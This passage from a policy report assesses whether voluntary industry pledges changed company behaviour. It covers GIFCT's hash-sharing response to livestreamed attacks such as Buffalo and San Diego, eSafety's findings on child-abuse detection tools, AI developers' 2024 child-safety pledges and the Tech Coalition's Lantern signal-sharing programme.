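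| Buffalo, May 2022 (Twitch) | At most 28 viewers | Within two minutes of the first shots | Over three million views on other sites |
| Memphis, September 2022 (Facebook) | No figure from Ofcom | No figure from Ofcom | Less than Buffalo |
| Orem, Utah, September 2025 (graphic videos on social media) | No attacker's stream reported | Many copies still up two days later | Millions of views within hours |
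| San Diego, May 2026 (private video calls) | At least three viewers | Call continued until the attackers were dead | Copies on Discord and gore sites |

The size of the live audience says very little about what happens later, because a single viewer with a recording is enough.

### Buffalo, from the first shots to the copies

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. He had seen the Christchurch footage online and copied that attacker's methods, including the use of a helmet camera. According to Ofcom, his diary shows that Facebook was his first choice for the stream. He chose Twitch instead partly because people could watch there without an account. In May 2019, the month of the Call's launch, Facebook had also restricted live streaming for users who broke certain rules. This is some evidence that the companies followed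 through on their livestreaming promise, but a determined attacker could use another service.

The stream ran for just under 25 minutes, with the violence only at the end, and Twitch cut it within two minutes of the first shots. By then, at most 28 people had watched any of it. Ofcom's summary states that the whole stream lasted less than two minutes, but that was Twitch's reaction time.

Twitch responded quickly but too late to prevent a recording, which Ofcom thinks a viewer probably made. Jacob Berntsson of Tech Against Terrorism told TIME that "an audience was ready and prepared to download this kind of stuff".

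The shooting began at about 2:30 p.m. GIFCT activated its protocol at 4:52 p.m., according to its *Incident Response* (2022). That delay of about two hours and 20 minutes is slightly longer than Ofcom's "approximately 2 hours". Members were exchanging information in the meantime, and each could remove the video from its own service. But GIFCT opened the database to hashes of the footage only after the activation. By then, people had had more than two hours to copy it. Squire's *Digital Threat Report* describes many altered versions, including an audio remix that someone later titled with the time the shooting began.

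The activation lasted until 6:31 p.m. the next day. In those 25 and a half hours, members added about 870 distinct items (740 images and 130 videos). GIFCT acknowledged that this figure doesn't show how often people viewed or shared the footage, but reasonably took it as a sign of "significant adversarial attempts" to produce variants. Some of those attempts worked. TIME reported that users had added text, cropped the picture or blurred it, apparently to get past automatic removal.

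The database also had a large gap when the attack happened. It didn't yet cover links or PDF documents, which GIFCT had announced in 2021 that it would start hashing. Facebook told Ofcom that people on its services had mainly shared links to copies hosted elsewhere rather than the video itself. Image and video hashes couldn't detect those links, and many of the small sites that hosted the copies weren't GIFCT members, so they couldn't use the database. By 19 May, Tech Against Terrorism had found 105 unique copies of the stream and the attacker's manifesto across 26 platforms.

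Companies inside GIFCT were also slow to remove footage. The Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* reported more than three million views across several sites. Some links stayed on Facebook for up to nine hours, and clips were still on Twitter after a day. HSToday reported that five days after the attack, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that monitors extremism, could still find the footage on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and several other platforms. Wider membership might have closed some gaps, but it wouldn't have fixed the delays at Facebook and Twitter, two of GIFCT's founders.

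### Ofcom's two verdicts

Ofcom's report is the most detailed official study of an activation, but its summary and main text give different impressions of whether the protocols work. In the summary, Ofcom credits the Call, GIFCT, the EU Internet Forum and Tech Against Terrorism with "a notable impact" on the spread of attack footage since Christchurch, especially through their crisis protocols. In the main text, it compares Buffalo with Memphis, where a gunman streamed part of a series of shootings on Facebook in September 2022. GIFCT activated the same protocol for both attacks, but the Buffalo footage spread much further. Ofcom concluded that industry responses "appear to have played very little role in determining spread". It thought that ideology and a small group of dedicated followers explained the difference, since the Memphis attacker seemed to have no political cause.

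The two statements can both be true. Suppose a protocol halves the views of any attack video, so one video gets five million views instead of ten million, and another gets 100,000 instead of 200,000. The protocol has prevented 5.1 million views, but it isn't the reason the first video was more popular than the second.

Little evidence supports either statement, though. In the main text, Ofcom attributes the praise to "some experts" and limits it to GIFCT's member platforms, but the summary omits that limit. Ofcom interviewed GIFCT, the Call's staff and several platforms as well as independent researchers, and it doesn't say which of them gave the favourable view. It also gives no measure of how much the spread had fallen.

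Two cases can't show whether the Buffalo video spread further than the Memphis footage because it had a more devoted audience or because companies removed the Memphis footage faster. Ofcom's explanation, the audience, is plausible, since admirers of earlier far-right attackers had an obvious reason to promote the Buffalo video. But GIFCT activating its protocol both times doesn't mean that companies responded equally well. The attackers used different services, and Ofcom gives neither the size of the live audience nor the time to removal for Memphis. Facebook might have acted quickly enough to prevent most of the copying, which would mean that industry's response mattered a great deal. The evidence that the Memphis footage spread less also comes from a single organisation that Ofcom does not name.

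### What independent counts show

The best independent count since 2023 comes from Squire's study for the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US group that tracks extremism. The study used Pex's software for finding copies of audio and video to search more than 20 platforms for footage of the Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo attacks. The software can recognise altered copies and fragments as short as a second.

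Squire found at least 15,000 copies over five years, including 12,246 of the Christchurch video posted on the day of that attack. That leaves fewer than about 3,000 for Halle, Buffalo and later Christchurch uploads combined. The Halle and Buffalo videos therefore seem to have been copied far less on large platforms than the Christchurch video.

That is encouraging and fits the claim that hash sharing helps, but there are other possible explanations. Christchurch was a much deadlier attack and the first of its kind, so more people probably wanted to see or share the footage. Platforms had also improved their own detection. Pex's search clearly missed many copies, because Facebook alone had let through about 300,000 copies of the Christchurch video. The search also left out Telegram and the fringe sites where such footage tends to stay up.

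The study's findings are worse for the period after the first few days. In 2024 Squire's team still found dozens of copies on mainstream platforms, many of them unedited. Vimeo removed six Christchurch videos within a day of a report, but ten more had appeared a few months later. X took 17 days to answer reports on 13 videos and said that none broke its rules. It then removed 12 of them when the researchers asked for comment. X belonged to GIFCT at the time, and the database held tens of thousands of Christchurch hashes. Unedited copies are the easiest kind to match, so X probably wasn't using the hashes properly, or at all. Tell MAMA, a British group that records anti-Muslim hatred, found that in both 2025 and 2026 a neo-Nazi account on X had posted a version of the Christchurch footage made to look like a video game.

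Copies also collect on gore sites, which specialise in footage of real violence. VOX-Pol's *Visits to Gore Sites Driven by Searches for Graphic Footage* cites earlier research that found hundreds of uploads of the Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo videos across 24 such sites. The researchers looked at visits to 21 of the sites after the murder of the US activist Charlie Kirk in Orem, Utah, on 10 September 2025. Visits rose by 110% over two days, while the footage was also widespread on social media. They returned to normal by 12 September, as the large platforms belatedly moderated the footage. The researchers concluded that removal from social media had not driven people to the gore sites. Interest in the video may have been fading anyway, but the data do not support the idea that moderation makes things worse.

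### Attacks that the protocol does not fit

GIFCT issued only an Incident Advisory for the Kirk footage, which doesn't open the hash database, because hash sharing is limited to material that an attacker or accomplice made. That rule leaves out bystander footage, however far it spreads. Tech Against Terrorism's *Urgent Call for Platform Accountability* (2025) described millions of views within hours and called the platforms' response a "catastrophic failure".

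There is good reason to be cautious about removing a witness's video, because it can be evidence or news. VOX-Pol's *After the Attack* asks when freedom of speech and public interest should protect such footage, but also points out that terrorists have used it in their own propaganda. A bystander's video may distress viewers as much as the killer's, but the case for removing every copy of it is weaker. Age limits and warnings, which Tech Against Terrorism also demanded, would reduce some of the harm while preserving the record of a public event.

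The attack on the Islamic Center of San Diego on 18 May 2026 raised a different problem because the two teenage attackers showed it on a video call instead of broadcasting it to the public. They killed three men before their own deaths, and their writings named the Christchurch attacker as a model. CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show* found that one viewer was on a call with them over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and pointed a phone at the screen so that a second person could watch through Discord. The second viewer recorded it and alerted a third, who urged the others to get someone to call the police, though it isn't clear that anyone did.

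There was no public stream of the San Diego mosque shooting for moderators to cut. The recording later appeared on Discord and a gore site, according to ISD's *The San Diego mosque shooting and the rise of online subcultures*. Jones, Tamsut and Camino Gonzalez (2026), in *Updates*, report that police received the first alert at around midday local time. GIFCT (2026) activated its protocol roughly 20 hours after that alert, at 11:18 a.m. Eastern time the next day. This delay looks much worse than the one after the Buffalo attack, but part of the gap may be the time before anyone posted the recording publicly. By the time GIFCT closed the activation on 21 May, members had added about 110 distinct items.

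Prosecutors have since tried another approach to people who pass on such footage. In August 2026 a North Carolina grand jury indicted a 17-year-old girl for murder by aiding and abetting, according to the Associated Press' *Teen charged for recording livestream of San Diego mosque shooting* (2026). She had recorded the stream and spread the attackers' writings.

### The risk to lawful speech

Hash sharing can also remove material that should stay up. A hash identifies an image but doesn't record why someone posted it, so a clip in a news report can match the same clip in propaganda. Ofcom warned that a shared database magnifies such errors, because one company's mistake can affect the users of many other companies.

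Those users may struggle to get the mistake corrected. Someone whose post is removed can appeal to the platform, but a different company may have supplied the hash. As GIFCT describes the process, only members decide whether a hash leaves the database. A journalist could win an appeal on one platform and still have the same clip blocked on another. The list holds only hashes, which protects people from seeing the material but also makes it hard for outsiders to check for errors.

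GIFCT replies that when one member adds a hash, other members don't automatically remove the matching content, because each applies its own rules. It says every member must let users appeal, and that it limits the database to severe material on which its members broadly agree.

That reply is accurate about the database, but companies can still set their own systems to remove posts that match a shared hash automatically. Sonderby explained that after Christchurch, Facebook hashed the original video and then automatically removed copies that looked similar. For the user, the result is the same whether GIFCT or the company automated the removal. About three-quarters of the hashes that GIFCT labels by type of behaviour are for glorifying terrorist acts, a category in which context matters a great deal.

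BSR, a consultancy that assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights, recommended that it consider replacing its company-run board within two years with one that included other groups. In 2025 GIFCT added two elected seats to the board, but Discord and Twitch won them, so companies still make the decisions. START, a US centre for the study of terrorism, recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, which GIFCT planned to adopt during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. As a safeguard, members can already comment on one another's hashes. Most comments agree with the original label, but by the end of 2025 members had commented on only about 2% of the hashes.

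## Did child safety pledges change what companies do?

Companies disagree about whether footage of an attack is propaganda or news, but none of them defends hosting child sexual abuse material. If voluntary pledges can change what companies do, they should work here. Yet more than two years after large companies endorsed the five governments' Voluntary Principles, some of them still weren't checking major services for known abuse images. Most of the documented improvements came after an Australian regulator began demanding answers.

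### What the companies promised

The governments launched the principles in Washington on 5 March 2020 after consulting six technology companies. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Turning principles into action* lists Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Roblox, Snap and Twitter as the initial supporters, presumably the same six companies. TikTok committed to promoting and supporting the principles that same month, according to *TikTok joins WePROTECT Global Alliance to combat online child sexual exploitation* (Keenan, Collins and Manjunath, 2020).

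The first five principles cover known abuse material, new material, grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse them), the recruitment of children for abuse, and livestreamed abuse. The other six cover search results, extra protection for children, images that look legal but are connected to abuse, product design, cooperation, and reporting.

A breach would be very hard to prove. Under the second principle, companies "seek to identify and combat" the spread of new material and "take appropriate action under their terms of service". Suppose an email provider tests a tool for finding new abuse images, but drops it after deciding that it makes too many mistakes. The provider did seek to identify the images, and acting only when users complain may well be "appropriate" under terms of service that it wrote itself.

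The full text, which the US Department of Justice published, lets companies choose the principles that fit their own risks and also take into account "technical limitations, available resources, and legal and privacy considerations". Its firmest duty is to report abuse to the authorities, which US law already required of American companies.

The WeProtect Global Alliance, which had 97 governments, 25 technology companies and 30 civil society organisations as members in 2020, promotes the principles and lists the companies that endorse them. It warns on the same page that being listed doesn't mean a company has implemented anything.

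### The reporting that was supposed to follow

Under the last principle, companies "seek to regularly publish or share meaningful data and insights" on their efforts. The words "or share" allow a company to brief a government privately and publish nothing.

Two years later, the governments seemed to lack information about what companies were doing. In the Five Country Ministerial's *5 Country Ministerial Statement on the Second Anniversary* (2022), ministers counted sixteen endorsers. They wrote that they "trust each company is taking action", but asked the companies to share more about their decisions and the steps they were taking. They also complained that fifteen industry members of WeProtect and thirteen members of the Technology Coalition, an industry body against child abuse, had not endorsed the principles.

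The ministers wanted common measures that would make companies' reports comparable. The industry responded with a voluntary framework, and the Tech Coalition's *Trust framework* (2025) still offers companies only "principles-based guidance". Public reporting has grown slowly. The OECD's *Transparency reporting on child sexual exploitation and abuse online 2025* (2025) found that 25 of the 50 largest content-sharing services published reports on the subject, up from 20 in its 2023 paper, and that their measures and methods still varied widely. Like the OECD's counts of reports on terrorist content, these figures don't separate signatories from other companies.

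### What Australia's regulator found out

The best evidence comes from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. The Australian government's "Basic Online Safety Expectations" for online services are not binding, but eSafety can send a company a legal notice with detailed questions about how it meets them, and a company that fails to answer can be fined.

eSafety sent its first notices about child abuse in August 2022, to Apple, Meta, WhatsApp, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and the video chat site Omegle. A second round went to Google, Twitter, TikTok, Twitch and Discord in February 2023. In July 2024 eSafety ordered eight companies to report every six months for two years. It has published three reports from that series so far, in August 2025, February 2026 and July 2026, and the latest covers the second half of 2025. Roblox, one of the six initial supporters, was in none of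 these rounds.

The notices cover many of the same issues as the Voluntary Principles, though they were not designed to test whether companies followed them. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2023) notes that Twitter, Google, TikTok and Twitch's owner Amazon had endorsed the principles, and that the answers could help show how these companies were carrying them out. It does not name Discord, the fifth company in that round, as an endorser.

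The table gives the most recent published position for each company. The entries for X (formerly Twitter), TikTok and Twitch come from the 2023 report and may be out of date.

| Company | Endorsed the principles? | Matches known images and videos | Detects new images | Detects abuse in live video | Detects grooming | Detects sexual extortion scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Not on Messages | YouTube, Gemini and suspicious Drive accounts | YouTube, not Meet | Gaps | YouTube only |
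| Meta | Yes, as Facebook | No gap named | No gap named | Facebook and Instagram streams, not Messenger calls | No gap named | Yes, but limited in private messages |
| WhatsApp | Its owner, Meta, did | No gap named | No gap named | No | Gaps | Channels and user reports only |
| Microsoft | Yes | OneDrive files, Outlook image attachments | Xbox only | Teams calls, since late 2025 | Gaps | Xbox only |
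| Snap | Yes | No gap named | Not in private chats and stories unless reported | No | Gaps | User reports only |
| Apple | Not an initial supporter | Not on iCloud | No | No | Gaps | No |
| Discord | Not named as an endorser | Images, some videos | No gap named | No | Gaps | No, trial dropped |
| X (2023) | Yes | Images, not videos | Public posts only | No answer at first | No | Public posts only |
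| TikTok (2023) | Yes | Yes, except private posts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Twitch (2023) | Its owner, Amazon, did | Not videos | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Gaps" means that eSafety found a company did not have such tools on all parts of its services. "No gap named" means only that eSafety did not list the company among those falling short, which does not confirm that it had no gaps. The column on matching tools excludes encrypted messages, so WhatsApp looks better there than a user might expect.

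Sexual extortion is blackmail with intimate images, usually for money or more images. Offenders often follow scripts, so software that analyses language can flag likely cases for a person to review.

All of this evidence comes from what the companies told eSafety about themselves. A legal duty to answer makes false statements riskier but doesn't guarantee accuracy. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* records that X corrected its answer about livestreams after the 2023 report came out, calling the original answer "inaccurate due to an inadvertent error". eSafety also asked companies different questions in the early rounds and warned that a tool suited to one service may not suit another.

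Some companies didn't answer fully even when the law required it. The regulator eSafety found that Google and Twitter had failed to comply with their 2023 notices. Google gave generic or combined answers where eSafety had asked about particular services, and Twitter left some boxes blank. eSafety reported in *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge* that Apple and Google had not given the number of their trust and safety staff, and that neither Apple nor YouTube could say how many user reports of child abuse they had received. Google had endorsed a pledge to share "meaningful data" on this subject.

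### Did endorsers do better?

In the 2023 answers, the endorsers did better than Discord overall. TikTok used every kind of tool in the table, and Twitch used most. Twitter and Discord both lacked tools to detect grooming or known abuse videos, but Twitter blocked links to known abuse material and looked for signs of sexual extortion in public posts, while Discord did not. Discord's one clear advantage over Twitter was that it looked for new abuse images in private messages.

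This comparison is very small, and Discord is the only company in it that hadn't endorsed the principles. Apple can't safely be counted as a second, because ten more companies had endorsed them by 2022 and Apple may have been one of them. The endorsers may also have been doing more before they signed, and TikTok and Google have far more money than Discord.

The endorsers also differed so much that a parent could learn very little from knowing a company had signed. Google's own services varied too. Google lets other companies use CSAI Match, its tool for recognising known abuse videos. TikTok was using it in 2023, but Google's Gmail and Chat were not. In 2009, Microsoft helped to develop PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool for matching abuse images. In 2022 it was still checking OneDrive files only when users shared them, so it would not check known abuse images that someone stored there without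 sharing.

The tools a company has also seem to be a poor guide to how much abuse material it finds. eSafety asked each company what proportion of this material it had detected itself, before a user or an outside organisation reported it. TikTok put its figure at 94.4% outside the United States, while Twitch, with nearly as many kinds of tool, gave about 20%. Discord, which eSafety did not name as an endorser, detected 87.8% on its public servers and 44.5% on its private ones, both well above Twitch's figure. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Twitch left out material that it had stopped from appearing.

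Twitter's own figure fell from 90% to 75% in the three months after its change of ownership in October 2022. The company told eSafety that the figure had since improved. Twitter's endorsement of the principles didn't prevent the fall, and the public probably wouldn't have known about it without the notice.

### What improved, and when

Companies made improvements between the 2022 and 2023 reports and late 2024. Discord, Microsoft and WhatsApp expanded their matching of known material. Snap began looking for new material on Snapchat, and both Snap and Discord started using language analysis to find grooming.

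More changes followed in 2025. According to eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2*, Microsoft began checking all files stored in OneDrive, not just shared ones, and extended its checks of Outlook attachments from those sent from North America to those sent anywhere in the world. *Periodic notice Report 3* shows that Google began checking Gmail and Chat for known abuse videos in the second half of the year. Microsoft introduced a tool that detects live abuse in Teams video calls, the only such tool among the seven companies still reporting. Skype had used a similar tool from February 2025, about three years after eSafety first called for one, but Microsoft closed the service that May.

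Snap appears to have improved the most. Its moderators' median time to handle a report of possible abuse material fell from 90 minutes to 11, and the time such material stayed available fell from 3 hours 21 minutes to 18 minutes. But eSafety's 2022 report had found that Snap responded to user reports within four minutes. If the two measures are comparable, Snap had become much slower before this improvement.

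A company can produce an output, such as joining a safety organisation, long before it changes its behaviour. Discord joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gives companies a list of web addresses hosting abuse images, in 2023, but didn't begin blocking known addresses until the second half of 2025. A progress report in 2024 could have listed the membership as an achievement while users could still post every link on the list.

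Some practices got worse or stayed the same. Discord tested language analysis to detect sexual extortion of children in 2024, then stopped, saying the signals weren't accurate enough. Google told eSafety in 2023 that on Drive it used classifiers, programs that estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. eSafety's *Snapshot of the first regular report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2025) reports that Google ran them only after it had flagged an account as suspicious. Google may have cut back its use of classifiers, or it may have given a fuller answer to a more exact question.

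eSafety's own verdicts have varied in tone. In August 2025 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said that many of the old gaps remained "without any meaningful or tangible action", in a press release that also listed improvements at six companies. By February 2026 Inman Grant was calling the improvements "more incremental than monumental", as eSafety reported, which is a better description of the evidence.

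These changes are hard to credit to the pledge. Most endorsers signed between 2020 and 2022, but the improvements came three to five years after the launch, between one set of eSafety's legal notices and the next. Discord, which is not a known endorser, made several of them. This pattern fits eSafety's view that its notices are working, though eSafety has an interest in that conclusion. Detection software also improved in these years, and Australia introduced binding rules on child abuse material for the same companies.

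The principles may have had earlier effects that nobody recorded. The first answers eSafety collected describe practice in 2022, and there is no equivalent set from 2019. If a company added important tools in 2020 because it had just signed, eSafety's reports would show them only as existing practice. But companies had strong reason to publicise any such changes, and the reporting principle gave them an obvious place to do so.

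### Encryption, privacy, accuracy and cost

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. The company carrying the message therefore can't compare an image with a list of hashes on its own servers. Google Messages, Facebook Messenger and Discord's voice and video calls have adopted it since eSafety's first notices in 2022, and NCMEC believes its spread has contributed to a fall in reports. The Voluntary Principles don't mention encryption, so a company that has endorsed them can introduce it without breaching them.

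Encryption protects privacy, and a company that introduces it isn't necessarily neglecting children. But it explains only some of the gaps in the table. Teams isn't end-to-end encrypted by default, yet Microsoft had no tools there for detecting sexual extortion. Google didn't look for new abuse images on Gmail. Much of Discord isn't end-to-end encrypted either.

Apple has made the most developed case for a different approach. Responding to a shareholder proposal that asked how it had reached its decision on scanning for abuse images, Apple (2024) wrote that it was focused on "breaking the chain of coercion and influence" that makes children vulnerable. Its Communication Safety feature checks images on the user's device, blurs any nudity and warns the child. The feature works alongside encryption, and Apple learns nothing unless someone makes a report.

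This protects privacy well and may stop some children from sending a picture. It does less about blackmail because it detects nudity rather than threats, so it can't respond when an offender demands money by text. A child who wants to report the offender through iMessage may have to send Apple their own intimate image, and if the offender got the image somewhere else, there may be nothing in iMessage to report. Apple could fix the reporting problem by adding an ordinary reporting button, without weakening encryption.

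WhatsApp offers some evidence that encrypted services can do more. It can't read messages, but it looks for suspicious words and phrases outside them and uses other signals to find harmful groups. In March 2026, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced that Instagram would remove end-to-end encryption from private messages that May, which would take away the main technical obstacle to scanning them.

Other companies told eSafety that the tools were too expensive or too inaccurate. Discord said monitoring livestreams at its scale would be "prohibitively expensive" and would take resources from its other safety work. Twitter said that technology for detecting grooming was not yet capable or accurate enough, and that few young people used its service.

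The argument about accuracy has some force for new material but very little for known images. PhotoDNA, which matches known images, has a reported error rate of one in 50 billion. Thorn, a US non-profit that makes child safety software, reports 99% precision for its classifier for new images, so about 100 of every 10,000 files it flags are innocent. A company that scanned billions of private photos could expose many families' pictures to strangers unless it limited the search or set a higher threshold. But hotlines in the INHOPE network said that 84% of the abuse reports they handled in 2022 concerned material they had never seen before, so matching known files alone would miss most of it.

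Grooming is harder to judge, since an innocent joke and an approach to a child can use the same words. To protect privacy, TikTok let no human read the direct messages that its software flagged, although people did review messages that users reported. Twitch sent every flagged message to a human. Both companies had endorsed the principles, which are consistent with either approach.

Weaker measures that leave privacy intact may also achieve less. Snap warns teenagers when someone outside their usual contacts messages them. In Australia, 99.64% of those who saw the warning then opened the message, and 0.30% used the option to block or report the sender. The warning may have led some to read the message more carefully, but Snap's figures don't measure that.

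Complaint counts also can't show which company protects users best. eSafety received 2,206 complaints about sexual extortion in the second half of 2025, and people named Instagram in 695 of them, more than any other service. Yet Meta, which owns Instagram, had broader tools against extortion than most of the other companies in the table. The high count may reflect Instagram's enormous popularity, or the fact that its tools covered private messages only when users reported them.

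### The AI developers' pledges of 2024

In April 2024 AI developers signed Safety by Design, a pledge that two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, had drawn up. The Star's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. *The biggest AI companies agree to crack down on child abuse images* (2024) adds Anthropic, Civitai, Metaphysic, Mistral AI and Stability AI. Non-profits rather than governments wrote the pledge, so it isn't strictly a hybrid one, but it deals with the same harm and many of the same companies.

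Some of its promises are much firmer than those of 2020. Developers promised to keep abuse images out of their training data, to test whether their models could produce such images, and to release only models they had evaluated for child safety. A developer that released a model without this evaluation would clearly have broken its promise. But outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, and a developer can choose which test results to publish. Thorn is also less independent than an auditor would be, because technology companies use its software and both Meta and Twitch have drawn on it for terms associated with abuse.

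In 2025, Amazon reported a large number of suspected abuse images in AI training data, which is the most substantial sign of follow-through. The pledge called for this kind of check, although Amazon might have done it anyway. eSafety's notices provide a little evidence about Google. By the first half of 2025, Google was using tools to detect new abuse material on Gemini, its AI model, but it began matching known videos there only in the second half, more than a year after signing the pledge.

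Civitai, a site where people share AI models and the images they make, was an awkward signatory. *Top AI companies commit to child safety principles* reported that, when the pledge was announced, some of the site's pages already showed sexually suggestive images of what appeared to be young females. This is a baseline for judging whether the site changed afterwards, not evidence that it broke its promise.

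A government did prompt a second pledge that year. In May 2024, the White House called for action against image-based sexual abuse, which includes sharing or threatening to share intimate images without consent. Companies, campaigners and academics responded in September with voluntary principles meant as a guide for the industry. NNEDV's *Companies, Civil Society, Academics Announce Voluntary Principles to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024) lists eight company signatories, only some of which develop AI: Aylo, Bumble, Discord, Hugging Face, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok.

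Three of those eight answered eSafety's questions over the following year, and their records on sexual extortion differ sharply. Meta added sources to its lists of extortion terms and began extending an AI system for detecting grooming in Instagram messages to cover extortion. Microsoft used language analysis on Xbox but not on Teams. Discord ended its trial within months of signing. Google, which isn't listed as a signatory, joined StopNCII, a service that lets companies block intimate images using hashes supplied by the people in them.

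eSafety has now started asking AI companies the same kind of questions. It has sent notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub.AI, which offer AI companions, according to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations*, and the questions cover child sexual abuse material as well as sexually explicit conversations. None of the four is among the ten developers named as signatories of Safety by Design.

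## Did sharing leads and scanning voluntarily find more child abuse?

Companies told eSafety which detection tools they run, but little about how much abuse those tools find. There is more evidence about two voluntary practices. One is Lantern, the Tech Coalition's programme for sharing leads on offenders between companies. The other is scanning private messages for child sexual abuse, which lost its legal basis in the EU in 2020 and again in 2026. Companies have used Lantern to find offenders they had missed, and reports from the EU fell by more than half after Facebook stopped scanning, but nobody knows how many children either practice protected.

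### How a lead travels

An offender may meet a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and take payment through a third service, so each company sees only part of the abuse. Lantern lets a company that spots an offender share signals, which are pieces of information that could help other companies find related abuse. A signal can be a username, an email address, a web address, the hash of an image or video, or a keyword or AI prompt that offenders use.

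A signal must concern a breach of the sharing company's own rules against child sexual exploitation, and it carries at least one tag from a common list. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, companies review signals manually before uploading them. But the coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* suggests that companies may upload links they found in advertisements or discussions without opening them.

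A company that receives a shared signal looks for related activity on its service, investigates, and is supposed to act only if it finds a breach of its own rules. In one case, Twitch shared signals about activity it had already reported to NCMEC. Meta used them to find the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be coercing several boys into making abuse material. He seemed to be head coach at a children's football academy in the UK, and police later arrested him.

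Companies count an account as "actioned" when they enforce their child exploitation rules against it. The definition doesn't specify a penalty, so a temporary suspension presumably counts as well as a permanent ban. The content count covers newly identified material, such as photos and videos. The 2024 total for web addresses combines 12,033 that hosts removed with 123,044 that other companies blocked users from sharing, so most of that material may have stayed online. All these counts exclude action already taken by the company that shared the signal.

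### More signals, fewer actions

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies enrolled at year end | 12 | 26 | 31 |
| Companies supplying results | – | 10 | 26 |
| Signals uploaded | 768,044 (including earlier years) | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Signals with account information | – | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Accounts acted on | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Pieces of content acted on | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |
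| Web addresses acted on | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |

The 2023 figures for signals and actions are what remains after subtracting the later years from Lantern's running totals.

Companies uploaded more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024, but they acted on 69% fewer accounts and 80% fewer web addresses. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, a web page summarising the year, says growing participation was "translating into measurable results", but only the content figure rose.

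The Tech Coalition's full report never compares the two years' results. It says only that year-to-year changes reflect how companies process signals and track what came of them. That doesn't explain much, because the number of companies supplying results rose from ten in 2024 to 26 in 2025, which should have raised the count.

The most likely cause is that companies shared far fewer leads about people. Signals with account information fell by 87%, while links and hashes made up 96% of the 2025 uploads. A link to an abuse site helps other companies block it, but may not identify anyone. The Tech Coalition acknowledges this decline and wants to reverse it, but does not explain it. Companies may have become more selective, since in 2024 the organisation was steering them towards smaller, higher-quality uploads.

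Alternatively, 2024 may have been the unusual year. Companies acted on about 31,000 accounts in 2023, almost the same as in 2025. Lantern's membership more than doubled in 2024, and at least one new member checked old signals against recent activity on its service. There were more than 768,000 old signals, so a few large companies checking them could have caused a one-off surge. Outsiders can't tell whether one company accounts for most of the change because Lantern publishes only combined figures.

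Enrolment also overstates how many companies take part. Of the 31 enrolled at the end of 2025, 15 (48%) had shared any signals that year, up from eight of 26 (31%) in 2024, and 21 (68%) had reported what they did with other companies' signals. Cloudflare, OnlyFans and Zoom were among the eight companies that had enrolled but weren't yet contributing regularly.

Lantern at least has a rule with a penalty, unlike the Christchurch Call or the Voluntary Principles. Every participant must pass a yearly compliance review, and one that couldn't in 2024 had to leave.

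### Would companies have found the offenders anyway?

The Tech Coalition said in its 2024 report that the actions "would not have been possible" without collaboration through Lantern. This claim is too strong, because a company might have found the same account later on its own. In one 2025 case, signals from Meta helped Roblox and Discord find accounts they had missed, but also matched accounts that both companies had already removed.

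A small trial in 2024 gives better evidence. One platform noticed that offenders kept opening new accounts, posting abuse material and telling viewers to contact them under particular usernames. It passed the confirmed usernames to a second platform, which investigated and acted on 73.5% of them. The second platform had apparently not dealt with those users before the tip. However, the Tech Coalition doesn't say how many usernames were shared, and leads this well confirmed probably result in action more often than most.

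Payment companies may gain the most from shared leads, since a money transfer seldom shows what it was for. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* describes a pilot, begun in August 2024, in which six organisations shared 1,935 signals that supported 108 investigations. Signals from Meta led Block, which runs Cash App, to 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. Western Union said the leads on sexual extortion were particularly useful because it received very few from the police. Sharing probably helped these companies find cases they would otherwise have missed.

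### When a lead is wrong

A false lead about an innocent person can spread from one service to the next. The terrorist hash database can also pass on mistakes, but Lantern's signals may include personal details such as a name or email address.

The Tech Coalition commissioned BSR to assess these risks before the launch. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) gives the example of a company that flags every exchange containing a certain keyword. Other companies may misread the flag because they receive it without the conversation. BSR thought such errors were more likely for grooming and sexual extortion than for abuse images, which have clearer definitions. It also warned that some groups, including LGBTQ people and sex workers, face a higher risk of false accusation.

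Manual review is the main safeguard, but it depends on the recipients doing it. BSR found that most participants checked signals by hand, but that others might act on them automatically, without verification. A company with few moderators has a reason to skip the check.

BSR made 19 recommendations. The Tech Coalition has since introduced yearly training and compliance reviews, and it asked BSR to examine the risks of sharing signals about AI-generated material and of admitting financial companies. BSR also recommended looking into outside audits and access for trusted researchers once Lantern had matured, but the 2025 report mentions neither. The report also gives no error rate or count of successful appeals. Companies deleted 44,210 signals that year, but this total doesn't separate mistakes from signals whose retention period had ended.

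### What report totals count

Lantern's results are tiny compared with the 21.3 million reports, containing 61.8 million files, that NCMEC received in 2025. But those totals measure reporting rather than the amount of abuse.

NCMEC reported that only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos companies sent in 2025 were unique, and imagery of one child has appeared in its submissions more than 1.4 million times. Another copy isn't evidence of another assault. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 sent reports in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than 75% of all reports, so a decision at one of those five can shift the world total.

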